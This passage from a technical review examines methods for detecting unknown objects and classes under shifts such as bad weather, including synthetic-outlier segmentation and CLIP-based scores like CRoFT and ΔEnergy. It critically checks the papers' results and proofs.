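MADOD's gain on PACS is also uneven. Its AUPR was 89.43 to IRM's 64.63 when the target was photographs, but only 27.60 to IRM's 37.21 when the target was sketches. The feature network began with weights from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, so MADOD helped most where the shift was probably mildest.

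The AUPR results on ColoredMNIST are hard to interpret. Plain training and DAML both ranked the images almost randomly, with AUROCs of 52.17 and 51.82, so both AUPRs should be close to the share of unknown images. Yet they were 10.72 and 34.85. The share of unknown images may have differed between the runs, in which case the two AUPRs can't be compared.

MADOD's added complexity doesn't clearly improve on the results of SODIUM, which came from the same research group and used the same test procedure. The MADOD experiments don't include SODIUM. With the best detector for each, AUROC on PACS was 88.68 for MADOD and 87.89 for SODIUM, a difference well within the reported error. On VLCS, the two were almost equal, with 79.71 for MADOD and 80.14 for SODIUM. On ColoredMNIST, SODIUM scored much higher, with 81.81 compared with 65.17 for MADOD.

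### Do the stand-ins resemble real unknown classes?

For the road camera, every pseudo-unknown image would be a truck, a bus, a car or a mixture of these. A network trained this way might learn to reject tractors and vans but learn little about rejecting deer.

MEDIC++ doesn't use stand-ins, but Wang and colleagues justify its balanced outputs with a similar idea. They suggest that unknown inputs lie between the known classes, where a balanced classifier is most uncertain. If the output changes linearly between two images, its value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two images. With the confidences for sketches given above, this average is 0.46 for plain training and 0.50 for MEDIC++, so the difference is small even if the argument holds. They describe the argument as intuition, not a guarantee.

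Two-dimensional plots of PACS features in the MEDIC++ and SODIUM papers give the assumption some support. In both papers, the unknown class appears mostly in the middle, among the clusters of known classes. Such plots distort distances, though, and the unknown class comes from the same dataset as the known ones.

The ablations don't show whether it matters how closely the pseudo-unknowns resemble the real unknown class. Removing MADOD's energy loss lowered AUPR on ColoredMNIST from 38.53 to 12.92, and removing SODIUM's lowered AUROC on all three datasets. These experiments compare training with pseudo-unknowns to training without them, but none of them varied the resemblance or used unrelated images instead.

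PACS is also a favourable test of the assumption. When horses are the unknown class, the network can train on similar classes (dogs, elephants and giraffes), but when guitars are the unknown class, it has nothing similar to train on. Both papers average over the choice of unknown class, which hides any such difference. MADOD's AUPR on sketches has a standard error of 16.7 points, so results varied greatly between runs, but it isn't possible to tell how much of this variation came from the choice of class.

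In an experiment by Li and colleagues, training on cups helped with bottles but not with hamsters, which suggests that resemblance matters. The experiment used a single network without meta-learning or restyling, so MADOD or SODIUM might generalise better.

A direct test would need only two training runs of MADOD, both with horses as the unknown class. The left-out classes would be dogs, elephants and giraffes in one run, and guitars and houses in the other. If MADOD detected horses equally well both times, a team with three vehicle classes would have some reason to expect it to reject deer.

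## Synthetic images that contain both shifts, for road-scene segmentation

SODIUM can build its training images only from the known classes. A modern image generator can draw a snowy street with a crate on it, so one training image contains both a shifted known class and an unknown object. Most work on this idea is about semantic segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel ("road", "car", "sky") instead of one class to the whole image.

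Segmentation makes the combined task harder. A classifier accepts or rejects a whole photograph, but a segmentation model shown a crate on a snowy road should label the snowy pixels "road" and flag only the crate. The snow covers most of the picture and the crate very little, so a detector that reacts to weather may flag the entire scene. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.12% of pixels are anomalous in RoadObstacle21, a benchmark of objects lying on roads. If a detector finds 95% of those pixels and also flags 1% of the normal ones, about nine in ten flagged pixels are false alarms.

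### Pixel-level metrics

The usual measure of labelling is intersection over union (IoU). For one class,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}},$$

where TP counts the pixels correctly given that class, FP the pixels wrongly given it, and FN the pixels of that class that the model missed. Suppose an image has 100 car pixels, and the model labels 90 of them "car" along with 60 pixels of road. It has found 90% of the car, but the IoU is 90/160, or 56%. The mean over all classes is called mIoU.

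For anomalies, papers report average precision (AP), which measures the same thing as AUPR, and FPR95. Here FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, which is the opposite of its meaning in earlier sections. The normal pixels come from the same image as the anomaly and share its weather, so a detector that flags snow gets a high FPR95. The mIoU still counts a correctly labelled road pixel as correct even if the detector would flag it.

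### Drawing the weather and the object together

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, generate their training images in four steps:

1. Take the label map of an image from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and paste in the outline of an object whose class Cityscapes doesn't have. The outlines come from ADE20K, a general image collection.
2. Give the map to ControlNet, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion follow a given layout. A text prompt names the object, one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night.
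3. Run two checks. One network traces the object in the generated image, and the image fails if the tracing and the pasted outline have an IoU below 0.7. An existing segmentation model then scores the object, and a very low uncertainty also counts as a failure, because the generator has probably drawn a known class instead.
4. Redraw the failures, and adjust the outlines of the remaining objects to match what the generator drew.

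The generator redraws the whole scene, so cars change colour, pedestrians change clothes, and the crate gets the same light as the road. Older methods cut objects out of photos in the COCO dataset and paste them into street scenes. Xia and colleagues warn that a network trained on these images may learn to detect mismatched lighting and scale rather than the unfamiliar object.

However, the uncertainty check can discard useful images. If the generator draws a realistic deer and the existing model confidently labels it "person", the check removes the image, even though the unknown objects that the model confidently mislabels are the ones a detector most needs to learn.

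### Raising uncertainty for new objects only

Let $f(x)$ be the features of a pixel. Gao and colleagues add a second set of final-layer weights, $W^o$, and use it only to compute an uncertainty score:

$$u(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f(x) W^o_c}.$$

This score is the energy, computed with its own weights, which start as a copy of the classifier's. Training can therefore raise the score of an unknown object such as a crate without changing the weights that separate cars from trucks. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but the sign is needed because the loss is designed to give unknown objects higher scores.)

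The loss compares three kinds of pixel: $o$ from an unknown object, $i$ from a known class in an original image, and $c$ from a known class in a generated one. It sums

$$\max(0, \lambda_1 - (u_o - u_i)) + \max(0, \lambda_2 - (u_o - u_c)) + \max(0, (u_c - u_i) - \lambda_3).$$

The first two terms train the model to score unknown objects higher than known classes in both sets of images. The third applies only to matching pixels in an original image and its redrawn version, and limits how much the change of conditions can raise the score.

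With margins of 10, 5 and 5, suppose a road pixel scores 0 in sun and 4 in snow, and a crate scores 12. All three terms are zero. If the snowy road scores 9 instead, the second term is 2 and the third is 4, so training lowers the road's score relative to both the crate and the sunny road. (The paper prints $\lambda_3$ with the opposite sign, which would force snowy pixels to be less uncertain than sunny ones. The version above is probably the intended one, since it lets the margins add up: 5 + 5 = 10.)

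Training has two stages. The first freezes the network and learns only $W^o$. The second also adjusts part of the feature network and adds the ordinary segmentation loss on original and generated images. This aligns features across conditions because the network has to give a street the same labels in sun and in snow, with similar uncertainty, though no loss term compares the features directly.

Some generated pixels don't match their labels, so the segmentation loss uses only the 80% of generated pixels with the lowest loss. The excluded 20% will include drawing errors, but probably also correctly drawn cars that are hard for the network to recognise in snow.

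### Results in bad weather

Two of the benchmarks have labels for both known classes and anomalies. ACDC-POC consists of 200 real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with objects inserted by a generator. MUAD is entirely synthetic, and the test uses 240 of its images. The table gives results in percent for DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

| Method | ACDC-POC AP | ACDC-POC FPR95 | ACDC-POC mIoU | MUAD AP | MUAD FPR95 | MUAD mIoU |
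|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 3.92 | 55.50 | 46.89 | 1.34 | 72.78 | 29.47 |
| Simple augmentation | 2.09 | 72.79 | 48.60 | 0.99 | 81.08 | 29.42 |
| RobustNet | 4.39 | 62.65 | 47.41 | 2.27 | 58.64 | 32.18 |
| PEBAL | 20.67 | 14.35 | 45.59 | 7.81 | 47.56 | 29.08 |
| RPL | 77.84 | 1.20 | 46.35 | 27.70 | 24.45 | 29.86 |
| Outliers and augmentation | 80.65 | 1.30 | 46.76 | 20.97 | 20.37 | 27.83 |
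| Gao and colleagues | 82.41 | 1.01 | 54.12 | 36.08 | 18.74 | 31.33 |

Simple augmentation (such as changes of colour or blur) and RobustNet are generalisation methods. On ACDC-POC, they improve mIoU slightly over plain training but worsen FPR95. PEBAL and RPL, which are anomaly detectors trained with pasted objects, are far better at detection, but their mIoU on ACDC-POC is slightly below that of plain training. Gao and colleagues' method is the only one that clearly improves both mIoU and detection on ACDC-POC, though RobustNet has the higher mIoU on MUAD.

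The gain in labelling varied by condition and class. At night, mIoU was 35.4%, compared with 24.4% for RPL, but RPL was about two points better in fog. IoU for pavements rose from 37.7% under plain training to 58.2%, and IoU for walls rose from 17.5% to 40.8%. The road camera's three classes hardly changed, with cars gaining about two points and trucks and buses each losing more than one.

The specialised generalisation methods in the table are also not the strongest available. On the original ACDC photographs, without inserted objects, CMFormer reached a mean of 60.1%, compared with 51.61% for Gao and colleagues' method on the same type of segmentation network, Mask2Former. CMFormer's stronger image encoder probably explains much of the difference. Gao and colleagues also claim to surpass ISSA, but ISSA has a higher mean in their table, 52.5%. ISSA's row is identical to another method's,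 so the row may be a copying error. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, reports strong early results from large pre-trained models, and a new comparison would have to include these models.

### Generated data or better training?

Gao and colleagues also trained two existing detectors on their generated images without changing the detectors' training methods, then switched to their own method. They tested on real anomalies from RoadAnomaly and the validation set of RoadAnomaly21.

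| Network | Training method | Outliers | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | Mask2Anomaly | Pasted | 79.70 | 13.45 | 3.30 |
| Mask2Former | Mask2Anomaly | Generated | 85.47 | 22.38 | 1.55 |
| Mask2Former | Gao and colleagues | Generated | 90.17 | 7.54 | 1.04 |
| DeepLabv3+ | RPL | Pasted | 71.61 | 17.74 | 7.18 |
| DeepLabv3+ | RPL | Generated | 72.46 | 21.85 | 23.88 |
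| DeepLabv3+ | Gao and colleagues | Generated | 74.60 | 16.08 | 3.94 |

Gao and colleagues describe the generated data as a consistent improvement for Mask2Anomaly, but FPR95 on RoadAnomaly got much worse. For RPL, the new data more than tripled FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21. One explanation they offer is that RPL learns from the original network's predictions, which are unreliable on images with changed weather. The generated images therefore need a suitable training method. The comparison doesn't include the new training method with pasted objects, so it doesn't show how well the method would work without the generated images.

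The synthetic images seem to matter more than the details of the loss for predicting the labels correctly. Removing the separate uncertainty weights, the relative loss or the pixel selection lowered AP on ACDC-POC from 82.41% to between 75.67% and 77.99%, but mIoU stayed between 53.2% and 54.3% in every case.

On RoadAnomaly, adding images with changed weather helped more than putting both shifts in the same image. Training with generated objects but unchanged weather gave an AP of 83.66%. Adding separate images with changed weather raised it to 87.64%, combining both changes in one image raised it to 89.08%, and drawing everything in a single step raised it to 90.17%. The last two gains are small, and without repeated runs it's hard to know how reliable they are.

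### A street-scene detector with an "unknown" class

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) applies synthetic outliers to object detection, where the model draws a box around each object and names its class. Ordinary detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background, so they may not draw a box around a deer. The method, SynOE-OD, uses Stable Diffusion to paint unusual objects over vehicles or onto empty road, then trains the detector to find them as one extra class.

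With a ResNet-50 network, this raised AP for unknown objects on RoadObstacle from 12.0% to 48.7%. (For detectors, AP also measures how well the boxes fit.) Mean AP over the known classes (mAP) fell from 40.8% to 38.8%, partly because the method painted over labelled objects. Bicycles lost over a third of their training labels and 3.5 points of AP, while pedestrians and buses, which the method never replaced, lost less than a point each.

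Ilyas and colleagues didn't test SynOE-OD on known classes under covariate shift. They measured known-class mAP only on held-out images from NuImages, their main training collection. They tested detection of unknown objects on other datasets, but didn't score the cars in those images. The loss in snow may therefore be larger than the two points they measured, just as the damage from outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 didn't show up in accuracy on clean images.

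Their ablations give some evidence on whether training outliers need to resemble the real unknowns. ChatGPT supplied the list of 90 objects to paint, 20 of which also appear in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered the ResNet-50 detector's AP by at most 1.5 points, so the detector didn't need to train on the same classes it was tested on. But about fifty kinds of animal remained on the list, so a detector tested on sheep could still learn from antelopes and bison.

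The generator's errors did more damage. When Ilyas and colleagues tried to replace 9,952 cars with other objects, the generator produced another car in 1,307 cases. Training with these cars labeled "unknown" lowered AP for real cars from 54.7% to 51.0%. Using the original boxes instead of boxes fitted to the new objects cut AP on RoadObstacle from 46.9% to 1.3%.

### How real is generated weather?

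A network trained on generated images learns the weather and anomalies that the generator can produce. *ClimaOoD* (2025), the closest successor to Gao and colleagues' approach, makes it possible to check which weather the images cover. It generates streets in six kinds of conditions, then paints objects into them at plausible places and sizes. Liu, Li and colleagues retrained four anomaly detectors on these images and tested them on real photographs. RPL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly fell from 17.75% to 14.32%, but most of the other gains were smaller, and a few results got worse. They didn't measure known-class mIoU.

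Their generated test images are surprisingly easy in bad weather. Averaged over the six kinds of scene, RPL's FPR95 is 6.5% in clear conditions and 7.1% in adverse ones. (The paper's introduction gives a rise from 7.8% to 11.0% for the average detector, but its results table doesn't support this.) Xia and colleagues also tested RPL on ComsAmy, their collection of 468 real photographs from the internet, where its FPR95 was 43.60% in clear weather and 61.42% in adverse weather. ComsAmy also includes deserts and polar regions, and is much harder even in clear weather. Still, bad weather raises RPL's FPR95 by about 18 points on ComsAmy and only 0.6 on the generated images, which suggests that the generated weather is milder than real weather.

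Adding generated objects to RPL's training lowered its overall FPR95 on these photographs from 50.73% to 42.99%, although Xia and colleagues placed the objects only in ordinary Cityscapes scenes. Even with their full method, Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 was 31.52% in clear weather and 54.09% in adverse weather. Sandstorms, blizzards and rain were the hardest conditions, and Gao and colleagues' prompts include no sandstorms. ComsAmy can't be used to check whether class labels stay accurate in such weather, because it marks pixels only as anomalous, normal or ignored.

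The evidence on anomalies is more mixed. On Fishyscapes Static, whose anomalies are pasted objects, Mask2Anomaly had an FPR95 of 1.98% after training on pasted objects and 7.16% after training on Gao and colleagues' images. This suggests the detector partly learns traces of how the images were made. But on ACDC-POC, training with the generator that made the benchmark's anomalies gave an AP of at most 74.5%, compared with 86.17% for training on Gao and colleagues' images, so matching the generator isn't enough. Gao and colleagues' generator also renders distant scenes, small objects and text badly, and they attribute a three-point drop in vegetation IoU to poor rendering.

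A method can avoid this dependence by training without anomalies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines the road, treats gaps in it as possible obstacles and uses CLIP to discard those that are known objects. The method still needs a segmentation network that can find the road, which may be difficult under snow.

*DriveOSS* (2026), a driving benchmark with laser-scanner data from several environmental conditions, may be a better test of both shifts. Its open-set task combines the two outputs, so a model has to keep the labels of known classes and mark unknown points as outliers. In rain, the scanner receives visibly fewer returns from the road. If a model flags the wet road as unknown, it also loses the correct label, which separate AP and mIoU scores would not show.

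## Fine-tuning vision-language models for both tasks

Many of the methods above need examples of snow or deer, whether from deployment footage, images from several climates or an image generator. A pre-trained vision-language model may already have learned what both look like. CLIP, for example, was probably trained on many captioned pictures of snowy cars and deer. But it is hard to adapt CLIP to a road-camera team's own classes without losing what it learned in pre-training.

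### How CLIP classifies and rejects

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a feature vector of length one. Training brings the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To build a classifier, a team writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a car", and computes the cosine similarity between the image vector $z(x)$ and each prompt vector $t_k$:

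$$s_k(x) = z(x) \cdot t_k.$$

The prompt with the highest similarity gives the class. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images.

Dividing the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ turns them into logits, so the usual scores apply. For CLIP, the largest softmax probability goes by the name of maximum concept matching (MCM). Here are some invented similarities, with $\tau = 0.01$:

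| Image | Similarity to car, truck, bus | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in sun | 0.30, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.99 | −30.01 |
| Car in snow | 0.27, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.95 | −27.05 |
| Deer | 0.21, 0.205, 0.20 | 0.51 | −21.68 |

Both scores separate the snowy car from the deer here, but energy is more fragile. As Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, explain, the scores of an ideally trained contrastive model satisfy

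$$\frac{s_k(x)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x, t_k)}{p(x)\,p(t_k)} + b(x).$$

The first term measures how much more often the image and the text occur together than they would by chance. The second depends only on the image, so it raises or lowers all the image's similarities by the same amount, which changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. If the deer's similarities were all 0.07 higher, its largest softmax probability would still be 0.51, but its energy would be −28.68, making it look more familiar than the snowy car.

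### What fine-tuning can damage

Generic prompts rarely suit a team's images perfectly, so teams often fine-tune CLIP on a few labelled images per class. Updating the whole model could overwrite features that the known classes don't need, including those that distinguish a deer. Most methods therefore freeze both encoders and train a small set of added parameters. For example, CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors, and CLIP-Adapter adds a small network after the image encoder.

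Even light fine-tuning can do harm, because its loss covers only the known classes and rewards any feature that separates cars from trucks in the training images. If most of the cars stand on wet tarmac, the learned "car" prompt may match tarmac as well. That would make a deer on the road look more like a car and a car in snow look less like one.

The evidence that fine-tuning does harm is clearer for rejection than for robustness. *CRoFT* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treated 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as unknown. The shifted images came from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify. Untuned CLIP labelled 58.4% of the shifted images correctly and had an FPR95 of 77.3% with the energy score. Tip-Adapter-F, another adapter method, raised accuracy to 61.9%, 62.5% and 62.8% with 1, 16 and 32 training images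 per class. Its FPR95 also rose, to 79.6%, 82.9% and 85.9%, so rejection got worse with more training data.

CoOp was an exception to this pattern, improving both measures with 16 images per class. Accuracy on shifted images mostly rose with fine-tuning, but DPLCLIP, a method designed for generalisation, scored 95.6% on PACS, compared with 96.1% for untuned CLIP.

### CRoFT: an energy penalty and adversarial features

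CRoFT freezes CLIP and adds a linear adapter after each encoder. Let $z_i$ be the adapted feature of training image $i$, $t_k$ the adapted text feature of class $k$, and $\theta$ the adapter weights. The energy penalty is

$$L_e(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \sum_k e^{z_i \cdot t_k} \Big\rVert^2.$$

The logarithm equals the negative of the energy, so the loss penalises the slope of the energy instead of its value. Zhu and colleagues reason that this slope is zero where the energy of the known images is lowest.

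CRoFT also trains a linear generator $g$ to produce difficult versions of the image features. With $R$ for the classification loss, the generator minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_i g(z_i)\cdot z_i + R(g(z)),$$

which makes each new feature unlike the original while keeping its class recognisable. The adapters then minimise the same expression with the sign of the first term reversed, which draws the two features back together. If $L_c$ is this second loss, the complete objective for the adapters is

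$$R(z) + \lambda_1 L_c + \lambda_2\big[L_e(z) + L_e(g(z))\big].$$

For the road camera, the generator would ideally turn the feature of a car in sunshine into something like the feature of a car in snow, and the adapters would learn to treat the two alike.

The reasoning behind the energy penalty has a gap, because a zero slope doesn't imply low energy. With linear adapters, the slope is also zero when both adapters output only zeros. Every image, whether of a car or a deer, then has an energy of $-\log K$, where $K$ is the number of known classes. The classification loss prevents this collapse, so in practice the penalty probably limits the size of the features.

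Zhu and colleagues link the penalty to generalisation through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the classification loss curves as the adapter weights change. They split it into two parts,

$$H = C + M,$$

where $C$ is the curvature of the energy term and $M$ depends only on CLIP's frozen features. If snowy and sunny cars have similar frozen features, $M$ is similar in both conditions. If $C$ is also small, the loss has nearly the same shape in sun and snow. For weights $\theta^* + v$ near a point $\theta^*$ where both losses are flat, this gives

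$$|R_{\text{snow}}(\theta^* + v) - R_{\text{sun}}(\theta^*)| \leq |R_{\text{snow}}(\theta^*) - R_{\text{sun}}(\theta^*)| + \tfrac{1}{2}|v^\top H_{\text{sun}} v| + \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_H.$$

Here $\varepsilon_H$ limits the effect of $C$, and $\varepsilon$ covers the difference between the frozen features and the error of the approximation.

The bound assumes that $C$ is small, which the penalty doesn't guarantee. For example, the function $w^2$ has zero slope at $w = 0$, but its second derivative is 2 everywhere. The right side of the bound also contains the difference in loss between snow and sun at $\theta^*$, which is most of what a team would want to know. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that one penalty helps both tasks.

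### How much CRoFT improves detection

The next table gives results in percent with 16 images per class and the energy score, except that AUROC is out of 100.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shifted | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 78.2 | 58.4 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| CoOp | 82.3 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 82.3 | 62.5 | 71.7 | 82.9 |
| CRoFT | 82.5 | 62.9 | 87.2 | 52.0 |

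The advertised reduction of up to 25.3% in FPR95 is in percentage points, from 77.3% to 52.0%, or about a third in relative terms. CRoFT is only 0.4 points more accurate than Tip-Adapter-F on shifted images, so its main advantage is in detection.

The adversarial features contribute more to that advantage than the energy penalty does. With 32 images per class, AUROC was 77.3 with neither component, 78.4 to 85.2 with the penalty alone (depending on its weight), and 87.1 to 87.7 with the adversarial features alone. The complete method scored 86.5, so adding the penalty to the adversarial features didn't improve detection in this setting. Combining them did improve accuracy on shifted images, which was 63.07% with both, 62.78% without the penalty, and 62.24% without the adversarial loss.

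CRoFT also kept the energies of shifted images close to those of ordinary ones. After fine-tuning with 32 images per class, the median energy was −12.08 for ordinary images, −11.77 for shifted ones and −8.55 for unknown classes. The combined task requires this pattern, though the distributions still overlap a good deal.

It is less certain that the 25.3 points measure detection among shifted images. The results caption describes them that way, but the description of the experiment mentions only "closed-set data", which could mean ordinary images. *△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same researchers, reports that untuned CLIP with the energy score has an FPR95 of 76.72% for ordinary images and 83.94% for shifted ones. CRoFT's baseline of 77.3% is much closer to the figure for ordinary images, although the papers may have drawn different classes at random.

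The energy score also makes the baseline easy to beat. On PACS and VLCS, with textures, food and everyday objects as unknown classes, CRoFT lowered average FPR95 from 61.5% to 40.0%. The later paper reports identical energy results for untuned CLIP on these tests, which suggests that the data are the same. In that paper, MCM reaches 27.2% without fine-tuning.

### ΔEnergy: removing the best match

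ΔEnergy measures how much an image's energy rises when its highest similarity to any prompt is set to zero. The rise is large if the image closely matches one prompt and no other, and small if it matches all of them equally badly, as an image of a deer might when every prompt names a vehicle.

The method does this separately for each of the $c$ highest similarities and averages the results. If $\hat{y}_j$ is the class with the $j$-th highest similarity, the score is

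$$\Delta E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{s_k(x)/\tau} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \log\Big[1 + \sum_{k \neq \hat{y}_j} e^{s_k(x)/\tau}\Big].$$

A high value means "accept". The experiments use $c = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$.

The score is closely related to MCM. At this temperature, a similarity of 0.2 contributes $e^{20}$ to the sum, so the 1 in the brackets is negligible. With $p_j$ for the $j$-th largest softmax probability, the formula reduces to

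$$\Delta E(x) \approx -\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \log(1 - p_j).$$

For $c = 1$, ΔEnergy rises whenever the largest probability rises, so it ranks images almost exactly as MCM does at the same temperature. For $c = 2$, it also depends on the second-largest probability. Suppose a photograph of a car beside a bus has probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one of a deer has 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. MCM scores both 0.5, but ΔEnergy scores the first 0.69 and the second 0.49. Using $c = 2$ should therefore help with photographs that contain several known objects, which Li and colleagues found to be common in ImageNet.

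Zhu and colleagues offer two theorems for preferring ΔEnergy to MCM, but neither gives a practical reason. The first is that ΔEnergy makes the difference between known and unknown inputs larger. A larger difference can come from stretching the scale, which doesn't change the order of the inputs, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. The second is that ΔEnergy accepts fewer unknown inputs than MCM at the same numerical threshold, provided that the unknown inputs' highest similarity is at most $\tau \ln 2$. At $\tau = 0.01$ this limit is about 0.007, far below the similarity CLIP normally gives even a poor match. The two scores are also on different scales, so they need different thresholds to accept 95% of known inputs.

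The next table gives their results for untuned CLIP on the ImageNet test. The softmax probability and MCM are the same function, so their results presumably differ because of the temperature. ODIN, mentioned earlier, refines the softmax score. CSP adds thousands of other labels, so an unknown image can match one of them instead of a known class.

| Score | AUROC, ordinary | FPR95, ordinary (%) | AUROC, shifted | FPR95, shifted (%) |
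|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.94 | 76.72 | 67.21 | 83.94 |
| Softmax probability | 85.64 | 51.72 | 78.64 | 69.20 |
| MCM | 85.81 | 53.34 | 75.66 | 70.30 |
| ODIN | 85.61 | 51.71 | 77.10 | 61.25 |
| CSP | 78.84 | 68.49 | 67.89 | 79.76 |
| ΔEnergy | 87.10 | 46.40 | 78.68 | 67.16 |

ΔEnergy is the best score on ordinary images. On shifted images, its AUROC is only 0.04 points above that of the plain softmax probability, and its FPR95 is almost six points higher than ODIN's. The 10% to 25% AUROC gains in the abstract are therefore over weaker methods.

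The table is consistent with the idea that the image-dependent term $b(x)$ harms the energy score, since the scores that cancel it do much better. But this can't be the complete explanation, because energy did better than the softmax probability on a standard benchmark with all thousand ImageNet classes as known and scenes, textures and plants as unknown (AUROC of 88.48 versus 74.98). The term may carry useful information about images that look very different from every known class.

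CSP has the opposite pattern. Its FPR95 on the standard benchmark is 17.51%, compared with 42.74% for MCM, but it does worse than MCM on the shifted images in the table above. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added labels work only when unknown classes look clearly different from known ones. The classes in one half of ImageNet are hard to tell by appearance from those in the other half.

### Fine-tuning with the energy change

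The same paper also fine-tunes CLIP's prompts with a related loss, called EBM. It takes the elements of the image feature that contribute most to the best match, keeps 40% to 60% of all elements, and sets the rest to zero. If $E_0$ is the original energy and $E_2$ the energy after this masking, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_0\, e^{L_\Delta}, \qquad L_\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[E_2(x_i) - E_0(x_i)\big],$$

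where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy. The second part rewards prompts that still match the image confidently when only those elements remain. In the paper's attention maps, removing elements that count against the match leaves CLIP's attention on the object, while removing those that support it shifts attention to the background. The loss may therefore teach the prompts to rely on the car more than on the snow.

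Zhu and colleagues justify the loss with a bound for $c = 1$. They state that if $L_\Delta(x) \leq \varepsilon$ and

$$e^{s_{\hat{y}_1}(x)/\tau} - 1 \geq (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\,e^{-E_2(x)},$$

then $\Delta E(x) \geq -L_\Delta(x)$. Reducing the loss would then push ΔEnergy up for known classes.

The proof seems to reverse an inequality, and the bound can fail. For example, if an image has logits 5 and 4 for two classes and masking changes them to 8 and 6, the loss is −2.81 and the condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. The bound then requires ΔEnergy to be at least 2.81, but ΔEnergy is 1.30. When the loss is positive, the bound only requires ΔEnergy to exceed a negative number, which it does for any image with a positive best match.

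The paper's second argument is that the loss gives the original and masked features similar Hessians. This assumes that the curvature of $L_\Delta$ is already small and that masking changes the features very little, which is doubtful when masking removes about half of their elements. The argument also compares each image's features with a masked copy of those features, not with the features of an image from new conditions.

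The experiments are more encouraging. The next table reports detection among shifted images on the ImageNet test, using 16 images per class. LoCoOp and GalLoP are prompt-tuning methods that use their own variant of MCM, called GL-MCM here.

| Method | Score | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | MCM | 81.59 | 62.58 | 76.38 | 70.30 |
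| CRoFT | MCM | 82.03 | 62.83 | 76.30 | 69.78 |
| LoCoOp | GL-MCM | 82.14 | 61.18 | 70.03 | 74.33 |
| GalLoP | GL-MCM | 84.51 | 61.75 | 56.97 | 91.17 |
| EBM | ΔEnergy | 81.52 | 63.28 | 81.90 | 65.90 |

EBM has the best accuracy on shifted images and the best detection, but loses a little accuracy on ordinary images. Part of its lead in detection comes from its score, ΔEnergy, which reaches an AUROC of 78.68 and an FPR95 of 67.16% without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises AUROC by about three points and lowers FPR95 by about one.

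CRoFT's result here is hardly better than the 70.30% FPR95 of untuned CLIP with MCM. But CRoFT trains its energies, and the comparison doesn't use them to score it. If the 52.0% in the original paper refers to shifted images, CRoFT would beat EBM by almost 14 points. If it refers to ordinary images, untuned CLIP with ΔEnergy does better than CRoFT, at 46.40%. A single table with both scores for each method would settle this.

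EBM with ΔEnergy raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.2% on PACS and from 75.1% to 81.7% on VLCS. Its average FPR95 was 21.0%, about the same as that of untuned CLIP with ODIN, whose six results average 20.9% (the paper gives this average as 17.9%). EBM's advantage on these datasets is thus mainly in classification, particularly on VLCS.

### From an "unknown" prompt to SeeCLIP

All of these methods use a threshold to reject images. An alternative is to give CLIP a prompt for "unknown" and reject an image when that prompt matches best. ODG-CLIP (Singha and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea to open-set domain generalisation. It learns the prompt using pseudo-unknown images that a diffusion model generates in the styles of the source domains.

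*The Finer the Better* (Wang, Duan et al., 2025) argues that such images often differ too much from the known classes. For example, if cats are a known class and the generator produces images of desks, the model learns little about rejecting tigers. The paper's method, SeeCLIP, generates images that resemble a known class overall but differ in some details.

SeeCLIP first finds the details that matter. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches with features $f_i$. For each learned query $q^{(k)}$, SeeCLIP computes a weighted average of the patches,

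$$v^{(k)} = \sum_i w_i^{(k)} f_i, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{q^{(k)}\cdot f_i}}{\sum_j e^{q^{(k)}\cdot f_j}}.$$

For a car, one query might select the wheels and another the windscreen. The method puts these vectors into the class prompt, along with a vector that describes the domain. The unknown prompt has learned vectors in their place.

To make a pseudo-unknown image, SeeCLIP adds a little random noise to the detail vectors and passes them to a diffusion model. A text prompt specifies an unknown class in the style of a source domain, and a negative prompt lists all the known classes. Given an image of a car in sunny weather, the diffusion model might produce something car-shaped with the wrong wheels or windows.

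The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ali}} + \alpha L_{\text{rep}} + \beta L_{\text{coh}} + \gamma L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The alignment loss $L_{\text{ali}}$ is cross-entropy over the similarities between images and prompts, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the detail vectors sparse. The other two control the position of the unknown prompt $t_u$. With $t_c$ for the prompt of class $c$ and $X_c$ for its images, they are

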